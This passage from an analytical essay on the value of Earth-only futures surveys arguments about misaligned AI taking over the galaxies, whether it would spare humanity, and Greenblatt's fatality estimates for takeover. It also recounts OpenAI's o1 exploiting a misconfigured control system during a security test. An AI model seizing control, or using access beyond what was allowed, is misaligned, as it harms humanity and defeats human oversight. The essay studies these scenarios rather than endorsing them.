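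Tarsney and Thomas use "existential catastrophe" for any event that drastically reduces humanity's future population, including one that leaves humanity unable to settle the stars but surviving on Earth for a very long time. Their numerical example compares securing a future of 10¹⁷ people, the same as the earlier figure for Earth alone over a billion years, with raising the wellbeing of ten billion present people from 1 to 1.5. The future people have a wellbeing of 2, and the background average is 0. On the average view, securing the future is worth about twice as much as helping the present people if there is no background population, 4,000 times as much with a background of 10¹³, and 40 million times as much with 10²⁰. A large background therefore makes securing Earth's future much more important relative to improving present wellbeing, but it also makes Earth less valuable relative to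 the stars.

### How many others there are, and how they fare

Animals that lived on Earth in the past form a background population, whether or not aliens exist. If only mammals count, about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, assuming 100 billion were alive at any given time, with one birth per ten animals each year. If all vertebrates count, a similar calculation over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. Tarsney and Thomas consider both estimates conservative.

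The earlier calculation of Earth's score on the average view used past humans as the background population. The next table repeats it for larger background populations, with the same assumptions about wellbeing. The best feasible future has 2 × 10⁴⁶ lives, with 10³⁶ in each of 20 billion galaxies.

| Background population | Earth with 10¹⁴ future lives | Earth with 10¹⁷ future lives |
|---|---|---|
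| Past humans (10¹¹) | 0.999 | almost 1 |
| Past mammals, weighted (2.3 × 10¹³) | 0.81 | almost 1 |
| Past mammals, unweighted (6.6 × 10¹⁷) | 0.00015 | 0.13 |
| Past vertebrates (5 × 10²⁰) | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0002 |
| 1,000 interstellar civilisations of 10³⁵ each | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻²¹ |

The weighted figure is meant to meet the objection that a mouse shouldn't count as much as a person. It treats all past mammals as mice, which have about 1/2,875 as many cortical neurons as humans, and also adjusts for lifespan. Tarsney and Thomas point out that the result is still over a thousand times the present human population, which is enough to affect many choices made today. But it isn't enough to make a long future on Earth look small. Past life on Earth is enough to do that only if each animal counts as a whole individual in the average, in which case past mammals alone remove most of Earth's value compared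 with the best feasible future.

If the ceiling is on the total amount of good in the universe, Earth's past matters much less. Lives with wellbeing near zero lower an average but add little to a total. The 100 billion humans who have lived so far are about a ten-millionth of the people who would live in common-sense utopia over a billion years. Only civilisations elsewhere could have brought the universe much of the way to that ceiling.

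The effect of their existence would depend on how they live. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that the average biosphere produces 10²³ wild animals over its lifetime, and that one in a million gives rise to an interstellar civilisation with 10³⁵ members. Those members would outnumber the animals by about a million to one, and their average wellbeing could be anywhere from very low to very high. If such civilisations are so rare that animals far outnumber their members, average wellbeing is probably close to zero and perhaps slightly negative, and the average view is close to the total view. In the published version of their paper, Tarsney and Thomas think it plausible that the background population is orders of magnitude larger than the whole population of the region we can affect. On that assumption, an Earth-only future does about as badly as on the total view, unless the background average is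 higher than future people's wellbeing.

A believer in the average view could refuse to count anyone outside the region we can affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the idea of making the world better, since an act could improve that region while making the whole worse. Refusing to count outsiders also sets people who share the same values against each other. In their example, Ann can create one person with a wellbeing of 0, who dies before Bob chooses, or one with −1, who lives afterwards. Bob then creates either three people at 5 or one at 6, ignoring anyone who has already died. If Ann creates the person at 0, Bob creates the one at 6, because that gives him the higher average. If she creates the person at −1, he creates the three at 5, because they dilute the bad life. Ann counts everyone, so her averages are 3 and 3.5, and she creates the unhappy person. Both would have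 preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

### A ceiling on what humanity adds

Someone who wants to maintain that one planet is enough, whatever happens elsewhere, can apply the ceiling only to the difference that humanity makes. Aliens then don't affect how close humanity starts to the ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such views violate stochastic dominance, the principle behind Tarsney's weaker rule for gambles. Under this principle, one should never choose an option if another is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some. Violating it seems irrational for anyone who wants the world to be good.

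Suppose humanity can either settle four nearby solar systems or send everyone on a distant voyage. The universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or to contain ten flourishing alien systems. If it is empty, the voyagers can settle 15 systems, but if the aliens exist, they already occupy the destination and the voyage adds nothing.

| Option | If the universe is otherwise empty | If aliens have ten systems |
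|---|---|---|
| Settle nearby | Humanity adds 4, total 4 | Humanity adds 4, total 14 |
| Distant voyage | Humanity adds 15, total 15 | Humanity adds 0, total 10 |

The voyage gives the universe an equal chance of 10 or 15 flourishing systems, and settling nearby gives an equal chance of 4 or 14. The voyage is therefore at least as likely to reach any given total. But if value follows the curve *d*/(*d* + 1), where *d* is the number of systems humanity adds, settling nearby scores 0.8 and the voyage has an expected score of only 0.47. A ceiling on the value of humanity's own contribution makes the worse gamble look better because the score leaves out the 10 systems that already exist whenever the voyage fails.

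*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) traces such problems to risk aversion about one's own contribution, defined as how much better the outcome is than if one had done nothing. Someone who maximises the expected size of that contribution avoids the violation, because the value that would exist anyway cancels out of every comparison. A ceiling prevents this cancellation because it makes each further unit of difference count for less.

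Greaves and colleagues also argue that this kind of caution can be self-defeating when many people share it. Imagine a thousand civilisations that each choose between one guaranteed flourishing system and an independent 50% chance of ten. With *k* at a tenth of a system, each civilisation values the guarantee at 0.91 and the gamble at 0.50. Yet if they all gamble, the universe almost certainly gets around 5,000 flourishing systems, compared with 1,000 if they all take the guarantee.

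Another difficulty is that the value of a second solar system depends on the baseline. Compared with extinction, it adds only about 0.04. But people who already live securely around the Sun might compare settling another star with staying at home, to see what difference their own generation could make. The second system is then the first thing they add, and it is worth 0.91. Anyone who accepts this kind of ceiling has to explain why it should apply to humanity's whole history rather than to a single generation's choices.

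Greaves and colleagues argue that caring about one's own difference isn't benevolence, though they don't claim it is always wrong. In their example, a man called Jon can help after a landslide. In a mild disaster he would save two people and one would die, while in a severe one he would save six and 14 would die. If Jon hopes for the severe disaster because he would save more people, he cares about something other than the victims. A defender of the ceiling could accept this and say that humanity has reasons besides benevolence to secure a good life on Earth. But then the ceiling no longer shows that an Earth-only future is nearly as good for the world as the best feasible one.

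### When distant lives resemble ours

On the Saturation View, lives elsewhere reduce the value of new experiences only when the experiences are similar. Forethought's draft calls the part of the landscape of possible experiences that a population covers its "footprint". We can ignore a background population if its footprint doesn't overlap with that of any option. Small populations will seldom overlap, because each experience covers only a tiny part of the landscape. Separability still fails, since distant lives can affect the value of ours, but MacAskill calls this failure tamer than the one in other views.

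He also thinks overlap should matter when it occurs. If trillions of perfect replicas of ancient Egyptian society had already existed, it would seem natural to prefer creating something new. Under soft saturation, though, modest overlap would make little difference.

The value of an Earth-only future therefore depends less on how many aliens there are than on what their lives are like. Suppose that life on Earth could fill one of ten equal regions of the landscape, and that a civilisation with the whole cosmic endowment could fill all ten. In an otherwise empty universe, Earth scores 0.1. If aliens have already filled the region that Earth would fill, life on Earth adds almost nothing, while settling the stars would still add the other nine regions. If aliens have instead filled those nine and left only Earth's region empty, an Earth-only future adds nearly everything humanity still could.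 A crowded universe can therefore raise Earth's score as well as lower it, whereas under a single universe-wide ceiling on the simple curve it could only lower it.

Critics reply that the problem returns when enough similar people exist elsewhere, because creating someone with a deep and happy life then adds almost nothing, though the life is just as good for the person living it. MacAskill can say that such cases involve astronomical numbers of near-copies, where intuitions may be unreliable. But the repugnant conclusion also involves enormous populations, and avoiding it is one of the main reasons for adopting the Saturation View. The critics add that nobody can find out whether sufficiently distant aliens have experiences like ours, although the answer could radically change what we ought to do.

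In an infinite universe, other civilisations may already have filled the entire landscape, and MacAskill says this may well be our world. On the simplest version of his theory, nothing humanity did could then make the universe better, so an Earth-only future, the best feasible future and extinction would all be equally good. He leans towards a version that uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities, so an extra happy experience still adds an infinitesimal amount of value. On the curve *x*/(*x* + 1), these gains are proportional to the wellbeing added at each spot. If every spot is equally full and counts equally, the theory ranks humanity's options almost exactly as the total view does, and keeping only Earth again means losing nearly all the value humanity could have added.

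## What happens to the resources humanity does not get

Most of the scores so far rest on the assumption that the galaxies humanity loses produce nothing of value. But in an Earth-only future an AI may hold those galaxies, and we can't infer what it does with them from the fact that humanity keeps Earth. On a linear view, what the AI does with them matters far more than anything that happens on Earth.

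Let *e* be the share of the cosmic endowment that humanity keeps, and suppose that people use it as well as possible. Let *a* be the value that the AI gets out of each unit of resources, compared with the best possible use. If the AI does something worthless, *a* is 0. If it does as well as anyone could, *a* is 1, and if it does more harm than good, *a* is negative. The whole future is then worth

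*e* + *a*(1 − *e*).

The affectable universe has about 2 × 10²¹ stars, so *e* is about 5 × 10⁻²² for the solar system. The AI's term outweighs humanity's if *a* is further from zero than *e*, whether *a* is positive or negative. If the AI used one star as well as possible and wasted the rest, it would produce as much value as a perfect human civilisation around the Sun.

The comparison is even more lopsided because people probably wouldn't fill the solar system with as much wellbeing as it can hold. Common-sense utopia has a hundred billion people. The AI's 20 billion galaxies would match its total wellbeing if each contained five equally happy minds. Five minds per galaxy that were as miserable as those people are happy would cancel that wellbeing out.

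Nobody knows *a*, so a total utilitarian who maximises expected value has to average over its possible values. A 1% chance that the AI puts a thousandth of its resources to the best use adds 10⁻⁵ to the score, which is 2 × 10¹⁶ times what the solar system adds. A 1% chance of equally intense suffering on the same scale subtracts the same amount. The total view's score for an Earth-only future is therefore effectively the expected value of *a*.

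On the total view, someone who can affect only Earth can ignore what the AI does elsewhere. It is the same in each of her options, so it cancels out when she compares them, and improving life on Earth is worth just as much whatever the AI does.

### If the AI's projects are worthless

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone and expect it to leave the reachable universe joyless as well. In *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a region of space ten thousand years from now in which collectors enclose every star and nobody takes any joy in it. Their reasons for expecting a joyless universe don't depend on everyone dying, so they apply equally to an AI that spares Earth.

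Yudkowsky and Soares think that a mind can reach its goals extremely well without being conscious. The chess computer Deep Blue works by estimating its chances of winning, and feeling pleasure and pain would not make it more efficient. Human decisions run partly on feelings because evolution started with signals that reinforce or discourage behaviour and added deliberation later. An AI that can redesign itself need not repeat that history. So if some feature of human minds survives into the distant future, it will mainly be because something wanted it to. An AI that started out conscious might remove its consciousness if it had no use for it.

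The chess example shows only that one narrow skill doesn't require consciousness. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't understand the general question well enough to answer it confidently. If forced to give a number, they would put the chance that superintelligence ends up caring about consciousness at "significantly less than" 50%, and the chance that it cares about happy experiences lower still.

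That is compatible with a positive *a*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI cares about happiness, and that it would then devote 1% of its resources to producing happiness as efficiently as possible. This possibility alone adds 0.001 to the expected value of *a*. So even if a worthless universe is the most likely result, the expected value of *a* can be above zero. William MacAskill's introduction to Forethought's *Better Futures* series treats both misaligned AI takeover and human extinction as roughly zero-value outcomes. An expected *a* of 0.001 is roughly zero compared with a flourishing universe, but it is still 2 × 10¹⁸ times the value of a perfect solar system.

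If *a* is 0, the earlier results for all three families of views do not change, including the total view's score of 5 × 10⁻²² for the solar system.

### If the AI's projects have value

The post *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues for a more optimistic estimate. An AI could enjoy reaching goals that look pointless to us, just as people enjoy owning luxury watches. Even a civilisation devoted to making paperclips could consist of conscious beings who like making them. Consciousness also may not be rare. Octopuses and humans both seem to have it, yet their last common ancestor was a simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, which suggests that consciousness evolved at least twice. Leading theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a sophisticated AI could process information in the same ways. Under preference utilitarianism, satisfying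 an AI's preferences has value even if the AI isn't conscious.

The post also questions how well people would use the galaxies. Few people are total utilitarians, many would rather preserve nature than replace it with computers full of happy minds, and most would spend their wealth on themselves and their families. Suppose humanity would get a value of only *h* from each unit if it had the whole endowment. The AI's takeover then reduces the value of each unit by *h* − *a* rather than 1 − *a*. If *h* is 0.1 and *a* is 0.05, the loss is 0.05 per unit, though both futures fall far short of the best feasible one. The post concludes that, on the total view, aligning AI with human preferences could be good, bad or roughly neutral.

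*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* describes most future minds as workers, who exist because somebody wants goods and services and who are conscious only if that is cheapest. A commenter on the post expects most minds to exist for other reasons, and thinks that people who reflect carefully on what to do with their resources will become more altruistic. That would raise *h*. Happiness that arises as a by-product is also likely to be a tiny fraction of what the same resources could produce on purpose. Earth would still matter little by comparison, since by Bostrom's figure of 10²⁵ minds per star, about 5,000 happy minds around each of the AI's stars would match a solar system filled to capacity.

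Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, warns against deciding the matter by sympathy. In a passage quoted in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he says optimists think of AI systems as our children, who will spread through space and make their own strange kind of art, but he finds it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and pursuing its own strange kind of profit. He also separates the claim that an AI's welfare matters from the claim that its choices would be good for the universe, since an AI could deserve kind treatment and still fill the galaxies with junk. The post replies that developers train AI largely on human writing, so even a misaligned AI would probably have absorbed human ideas about what is valuable.

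Christiano still thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors, meaning that he would rather give them control of the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. His question is mainly about the other stars and galaxies rather than people on Earth, so it is nearly the same as asking how large *a* is.

He starts from the golden rule. If aliens had to choose between handing their world to beings like us and running a serious risk of extinction, we might hope they would hand it over, which is some reason to do the same for others. He develops this into an odd thought experiment in which many civilisations each simulate the evolution of another intelligent species and then give it control of the real world. If they all did this, each would give up its own world but receive another, and all would avoid the 10% risk. Ruthless civilisations could cheat by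 accepting a world without giving one up, so the simulators would first test whether their candidates were willing to hand over their own world too.

Christiano calls this a hideously intractable way to build an AI. He uses it to argue that a mind can be a good successor without sharing its makers' goals. But the argument works best for minds that, like ours, arose through evolution and life in societies, and a commercial AI arises very differently. Taking the galaxies against its makers' wishes would also be some evidence that an AI had bad values. Christiano prefers aligned AI in any case, because it would give people more time to think before making an irreversible choice.

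He guesses that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align it, though further thought could move this to 0% or above 90%. If aligned AI would have led to the best feasible future, *a* and the total view's score for an Earth-only future are both 0.25. Everyone on Earth could live exactly the same life as in the case where the score was 5 × 10⁻²².

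Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* gives another reason not to assume that *a* is tiny. It finds it plausible that a randomly chosen human who used AI to seize power would be worse than AI systems that did so. Current AI models are more patient, honest and selfless than people, who fall far short of their own moral standards. But heavier training for economically useful tasks could make later systems less nice.

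If *a* is positive and the AI's good works count towards the ceiling, Earth can add almost nothing to the score on the same satiable views that made it nearly sufficient. An AI with *a* at 0.25 produces the equivalent of 5 × 10²⁰ flourishing solar systems. With *k* at a tenth of a solar system, the score is then almost exactly 1, and adding a paradise around the Sun raises it by only 4 × 10⁻⁴³. On the Saturation View, Earth would add more if human lives were unlike anything the AI creates, because they would fill a part of the landscape that is still empty.

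On a narrow person-affecting view, happy AI minds that exist in only one of the outcomes don't make that outcome better. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* describes another view, "human species preservationism", which values the survival of the human species over and above the lives of individual people. An Earth-only future secures that survival whatever the value of *a*. The post rejects this view as speciesist because it rules out in principle that an AI civilisation could be equally valuable.

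### Bostrom's preserve

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a case in which *a* is at its maximum. He imagines an AI that sets out to do whatever is morally right, and supposes that hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. This AI would try to turn the universe into what Bostrom, in *Science AMA series*, calls hedonium, matter arranged in the best way for generating pleasure. Human brains generate pleasure inefficiently, so everyone would probably die.

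Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, quotes a compromise that Bostrom then suggests. The AI could leave humanity "a small preserve, say the Milky Way", where people and animals could flourish for billions of years, and use the other hundred billion galaxies to produce pleasure. Bostrom says he would be inclined to prefer this, and that the preference is compatible with giving morality great weight.

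Using the figure of 20 billion galaxies, a hedonistic utilitarian would calculate that the preserve loses at most 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the best possible value, even if people produce no pleasure in it. A preserve the size of the solar system would lose at most 5 × 10⁻²². On the total view, an Earth-only future can therefore be almost perfect, provided that something else makes ideal use of the rest.

Haggstrom objects that the other galaxies are irrelevant, because they are the same whichever option Bostrom chooses. The choice affects only the Milky Way, which might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings as a preserve or 10⁴⁵ even happier ones as hedonium. On a utilitarian view, giving up so much happiness would be worse than every other wrong ever done on Earth. He compares the appeal to fractions with excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. Haggstrom shares Bostrom's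 intuitive preference for the preserve, but thinks it is inconsistent with taking this kind of morality seriously.

On the total view, Haggstrom is right about the choice, although the resulting future falls only a tiny fraction short of the best. The size of that shortfall indicates how good the future is, but given separability, it doesn't justify the loss. A satiable view fits Bostrom's reasoning better, since 20 billion blissful galaxies would bring value so close to its ceiling that the last galaxy could add hardly anything. But the flourishing people in the preserve could add hardly anything either, so the satiable view gives little reason to keep them.

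All of this assumes that hedonium is good. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that theories of wellbeing that agree about most practical choices today could disagree almost completely about such a future. If only conscious experience matters, a universe of "happiness machines" might be ideal, and rich human lives would waste resources. If wellbeing also requires things such as knowledge, friendship and autonomy, the machines might lack nearly everything of value. *Losing the Future* similarly holds that galaxies full of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure would be an incomprehensible tragedy compared with a more varied and complicated future. So even people who knew exactly what the AI would do could put *a* anywhere from near 0 to near 1.

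### If the AI's projects contain suffering

An AI might create suffering without wanting to. Pain helps animals avoid injury. An AI that needed enormous numbers of workers might give them something like pain if that took the fewest resources to control their behaviour. If it cared nothing about suffering, it would have no reason to look for an alternative. The danger is greater if very simple minds can suffer. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about efficiency suggests that such suffering is less likely, because an ideal decision-maker that doesn't need pleasure doesn't need pain either.

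If 1% of the AI's resources went to suffering as bad as the best experiences are good, and the rest produced nothing good or bad, the future would score about −0.01 on the total view. A perfect solar system could offset only one part in 2 × 10¹⁹ of that negative value.

The table shows the value of such a future on satiable views. In it, humanity has one flourishing solar system, and *k* is a tenth of a solar system. One unit of suffering is the amount that would cancel one flourishing solar system on the total view. The curve for bads mirrors the curve for goods, with a floor of −1.

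| Suffering elsewhere, in star systems | Goods and bads counted separately | Goods and bads counted jointly | Total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.91 | 5 × 10⁻²² |
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 5 × 10⁻²² |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 4.5 × 10⁻²² |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −0.09 | almost −1 | −5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 1% of all stars | −0.09 | almost −1 | −0.01 |

If the view counts goods and bads separately, a tenth of one star system's suffering more than halves the score, although it uses only one part in 2 × 10²² of the AI's resources. Improving Earth further can't compensate, because its goods are already close to their upper limit. So even under the view that seemed most favorable to Earth-only futures, such a future can be poor because of events billions of light years away, in a place that people on Earth may never hear about.

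The bottom rows show a different fault, which is that misery in billions of galaxies alongside a paradise on Earth scores only −0.09, barely worse than extinction. This happens because the value assigned to the suffering has reached its floor and the value assigned to Earth has nearly reached its ceiling. A lower floor avoids this but makes the view far more sensitive to small amounts of suffering. If the floor is −10,000 and the curve has the same shape, about a hundred-thousandth of a star system's suffering cancels everything good on Earth.

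A defender of the low ceiling might answer that it applies to what humanity adds, and that the AI's cruelty isn't humanity's doing. This is hard to maintain if "adds" means the difference between the world with humanity and the world without it, because the AI wouldn't exist if people hadn't built it. She could instead count only what people themselves do, but then her score would describe humanity's conduct, and a future with vast suffering could still get 0.91.

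Strict narrow person-affecting views don't count beings who exist in only one of the outcomes, so the suffering of minds that the AI creates makes the future no worse. Most people would take that as a reason to reject these views. Other person-affecting views accept the procreation asymmetry, on which miserable lives count in full. If happy lives can't make up for them, life on Earth couldn't outweigh the misery elsewhere, no matter how good it was.

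### If nobody uses the stars

An AI could also confine people to Earth and leave the rest of the universe unused, for instance because its makers had told it to prevent any settlement of space. On the total view, this looks equivalent to a worthless use of the stars (*a* = 0), unless life already exists elsewhere.

Other views distinguish sharply between the two. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that, from certain environmentalist or suffering-focused perspectives, settling other star systems might be a moral catastrophe however people shared them out. On these views, the only good outcome might be to keep most of the reachable cosmos as "an eternal nature preserve". An environmentalist who values untouched landscapes for their own sake could care about the rings of a distant planet as she cares about a glacier. She would think an AI that dismantled the planets to build machines had destroyed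 something of great value, even if nobody suffered.

The suffering-focused reason to prefer uninhabited stars is that any large civilisation is likely to contain some misery. Haggstrom describes an extreme version, in which an AI discovers that every possible conscious life contains more suffering than pleasure. The best universe would then have nobody in it. He doesn't think we can rule this out just because most people say they are happy, since evolution may have given us false beliefs about our own lives. If it were true, life on Earth would be bad too. Someone with a more moderate view could welcome flourishing on one planet, where people can keep watch over it, but oppose spreading life to places where nobody could prevent the worst suffering.

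On views like these, an Earth-only future may be the best feasible future and so score close to 1. But an untouched universe may still contain suffering. If other planets have wild animals, as Tarsney and Thomas suppose in their estimates of background populations, leaving those planets alone allows whatever pain the animals feel to continue. Environmentalists and people who want to reduce suffering may then disagree about whether to intervene.

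Someone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than the barren rock it replaced will think the preserve wastes nearly everything. The waste matters less on a satiable view with a low ceiling. The solar system still scores 0.91 on that view, and the preserve contains no AI civilisation whose suffering could lower the score.

### If aliens would take them instead

If nobody from Earth uses the stars, alien civilisations might. Suppose they would eventually take a fraction *c* of the resources that humanity could have reached, and would get a value of *b* from each unit. Leaving the stars alone is then worth about *cb* on the total view instead of 0. The table compares a universe without aliens with one in which *c* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.9. The numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows how common such civilisations are.

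| Outcome | Value without aliens | Value with aliens |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity takes everything and uses it ideally | 1 | 1 |
| Humanity keeps the solar system, and its AI leaves the stars alone | 5 × 10⁻²² | 0.72 |
| Humanity keeps the solar system, and its AI uses the stars with *a* at 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Humanity keeps the solar system, and its AI wastes the stars | 5 × 10⁻²² | 5 × 10⁻²² |
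| Humanity dies out, and nothing from Earth takes the stars | 0 | 0.72 |

If the stars are left to aliens, confining humanity to the solar system reduces the value of the future by 0.28 instead of almost 1. But an AI that takes the galaxies also keeps the aliens out, so on the total view, an AI that spares Earth and wastes the stars would be much worse than an asteroid that killed everyone. On the usual scale, where extinction scores 0, the wasteful AI would score about −2.6. Even if *a* were Christiano's 25%, the score would be −1.7. The AI would be better than leaving the stars to the aliens only if *a* were above 0.72.

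The comparison with extinction holds even if aliens are rare. Even if *cb* is one in a million, it is still worth 2 × 10¹⁵ times as much as a perfect solar system. A total utilitarian who was certain the AI would waste everything would therefore have to prefer extinction by asteroid.

Whether aliens would use the galaxies better than an AI from Earth is very uncertain. They would probably have evolved, and might have learned to cooperate and care for one another for the same reasons our ancestors did. The AI, unlike the aliens, would have learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Aliens might also build misaligned AIs and lose their galaxies to them, in which case *b* might be no higher than *a*.

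Satiable views have an awkward implication when the ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes, because all the flourishing alien systems that humanity's AI prevented then count against humanity. Under joint aggregation, subtracting more than 10²¹ of these systems from one good solar system brings the score almost to its floor of −1, however well people live on Earth. If the AI leaves the stars to the aliens, humanity's difference is again one solar system, and the score returns to 0.91.

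Narrow person-affecting views give weight to aliens who exist whatever happens on Earth, but not to aliens who would have lived in the lost galaxies and never come to exist. If the AI's probes destroyed an inhabited planet, its inhabitants would count as victims just as people harmed on Earth would. An Earth-only future could therefore be a disaster for them even if it did humanity no harm.

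## Would Earth be left alone, and how good would life there be?

The comparisons so far assume that the AI spares Earth. Whether it would do so depends partly on how much of its resources that would take. Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimates that an AI could preserve the planet using less than a billionth of the resources it will eventually control. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry ruined the surface would take less. Keeping them only as uploads (scanned brains that run on computers) might take about a trillionth.

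Sparing Earth would set the AI back mainly by delaying its expansion. Earth's own matter and sunlight make up almost none of the loss. Greenblatt expects that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. About three galaxies pass out of reach each year, so a month's delay would lose a quarter of a galaxy, or 25 billion stars. That is about 10⁻¹¹ of the cosmic endowment.

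### Why sparing Earth takes time

The AI's first factories, mines and power stations would be on Earth, and the quickest way to grow might be to keep building there. All the energy they used would end up as heat. Humanity now uses about 18 trillion watts, about 50% more than Ord's estimate. After six or seven doublings of energy use, waste heat would equal about 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth and warm the planet by about 0.7°C. After about 13 doublings, it would equal all of that sunlight and warm the planet by more than 50°C, even if nothing else about the climate changed. An AI that wanted people to survive on the surface would have to move its industry into space before then, even if it could grow faster on Earth.

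The danger to Earth from activity in space is that solar collectors could block its sunlight. Armstrong and Sandberg propose building a swarm of them from Mercury, which has a mass of 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity would take 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, about 80 minutes of the Sun's output. The work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. Their power launches material into orbit, where machines turn it into more collectors, which beam back energy for more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the collected energy is usable, that a tenth of the usable energy goes into lifting material, and that each batch takes five years to process. On these assumptions, the job takes about 31 years, and most of the mass moves in the last four. If each batch took six months, it might take about three years.

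Half of Mercury's mass could surround the Sun with iron half a millimetre thick at the distance of Mercury's orbit. People on Earth would notice almost nothing for most of the three decades and then lose their daylight over two or three years. Earth's surface would freeze within months, although the oceans would take centuries.

To prevent this, the AI would have to leave a gap in the swarm. Earth needs only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, but the gap has to be a larger fraction of the swarm because the Sun is a wide disc. At Mercury's distance, the beam of light heading for Earth is about 860,000 kilometres across. If the collectors avoided the whole ring that this beam sweeps out in a year, they would give up about 0.7% of the sphere. If they moved aside as Earth came round, the gap at any moment would be about one part in 70,000. Either loss is trivial for an AI with billions of galaxies,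 but the AI would have to decide early, when the Sun is the only star it has. To leave humanity the whole solar system, it would have to do without the Sun from the start, or use it for the launches and then give it back.

### Whether a low price is enough

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares asking an AI for sunlight to asking the French businessman Bernard Arnault for $77. Arnault had about $170 billion, and $77 is the same fraction of his wealth as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. He could easily afford to give it away, but he won't unless he wants to. Even if he spent his money at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about two billion purchases, and there are far more things than that to buy.

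Yudkowsky is answering one particular argument, that superintelligent AIs will ignore Earth because the solar system is so large. He adds that if an AI did care about people, the solar system wouldn't need to be large for them to survive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 billion watts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

Some people hope humanity could trade for its sunlight. They appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that a country can gain from trade even if it is worse at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both end up with the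 same food, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

But the example assumes that Sylvania goes on existing. Comparative advantage doesn't imply that what people produce with Earth's sunlight is worth more to an AI than what the AI could produce with it. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the cost of their hay, and owners sent some of them to glue factories.

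An AI might also seek only a small power supply. Yudkowsky doubts it, because companies want AI that solves hard problems, which takes persistence, and a company whose AI stopped working once it had enough power for itself would build another. He cites a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control system, used it to start the program, and made the program print the secret the model was looking for. This is good evidence that training can produce persistence on a set task, but much weaker evidence that an AI would try to take every star.

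Greenblatt and Paul Christiano agree that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would let them die. Unlike Yudkowsky, they think an AI is fairly likely to care a little about people, and that a little would often be enough. Christiano points out that humans, the only highly intelligent species we can observe, care slightly about weaker creatures. He thinks people would together spend well over a millionth of their resources on what such creatures want. If sparing humanity took a trillionth of an AI's resources, it would require a million times less kindness than that. He also sees little reason why training would eliminate such small amounts of kindness, especially when developers train AI on human writing and reward it for treating people well. One species is a small sample, but Christiano thinks it is better evidence than intuitions about how rare kindness is among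 possible minds.

Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would have at least slight motivation to keep people alive at about 85%, and the chance that slight motivation would fail at 20%. An impatient AI might regard a month's delay as a large loss. Several AIs racing for resources might be unable to agree to slow down. An AI might also neglect to protect people, since human organisations rarely do well at very small goals unrelated to their main work. People could also die for reasons unrelated to how much the AI would give up by sparing Earth. The table gives his original estimates, which all assume that misaligned AI has taken over.

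| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| AI that wants to kill people or alter them drastically | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people die on average, if expansion hasn't caused extinction | 5% |
| All causes together | About half of all people die on average | 25% |

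Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and their subject as very speculative. In later comments he raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%. His 75% figure includes cases in which billions die, and others in which the survivors live in shelters on a ruined planet or exist only as uploads, so it doesn't imply a 75% chance of an Earth-only future.

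### Two kinds of slight concern

A reader of Greenblatt's post objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of one's resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 will buy only peaches, unless she wants variety, rather than spend 1% of her fruit budget on apples.

The two sides differ on whether the AI's concern for people is worth a fixed amount or a fixed share of whatever it owns. The AI will accept a month's delay only if it values a preserved Earth more than the 0.25 galaxies it would lose for its own projects. If its concern is worth a fixed thousand star systems, it values a preserved Earth at 10⁻⁸ galaxies, which is 25 million times too little. But if its concern is worth a billionth of whatever it owns, and it owns 20 billion galaxies, it values a preserved Earth at 20 galaxies, or 80 times the loss.

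Greenblatt means the second kind. He argues that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy, because they care about who is already there as well as how matter ends up arranged. The reader replied that humans are notoriously insensitive to scale, and that a very advanced mind would be unlikely to share this trait. They therefore disagree about what would happen to an AI's concern if the AI became vastly richer, and nobody has yet observed a mind in that position.

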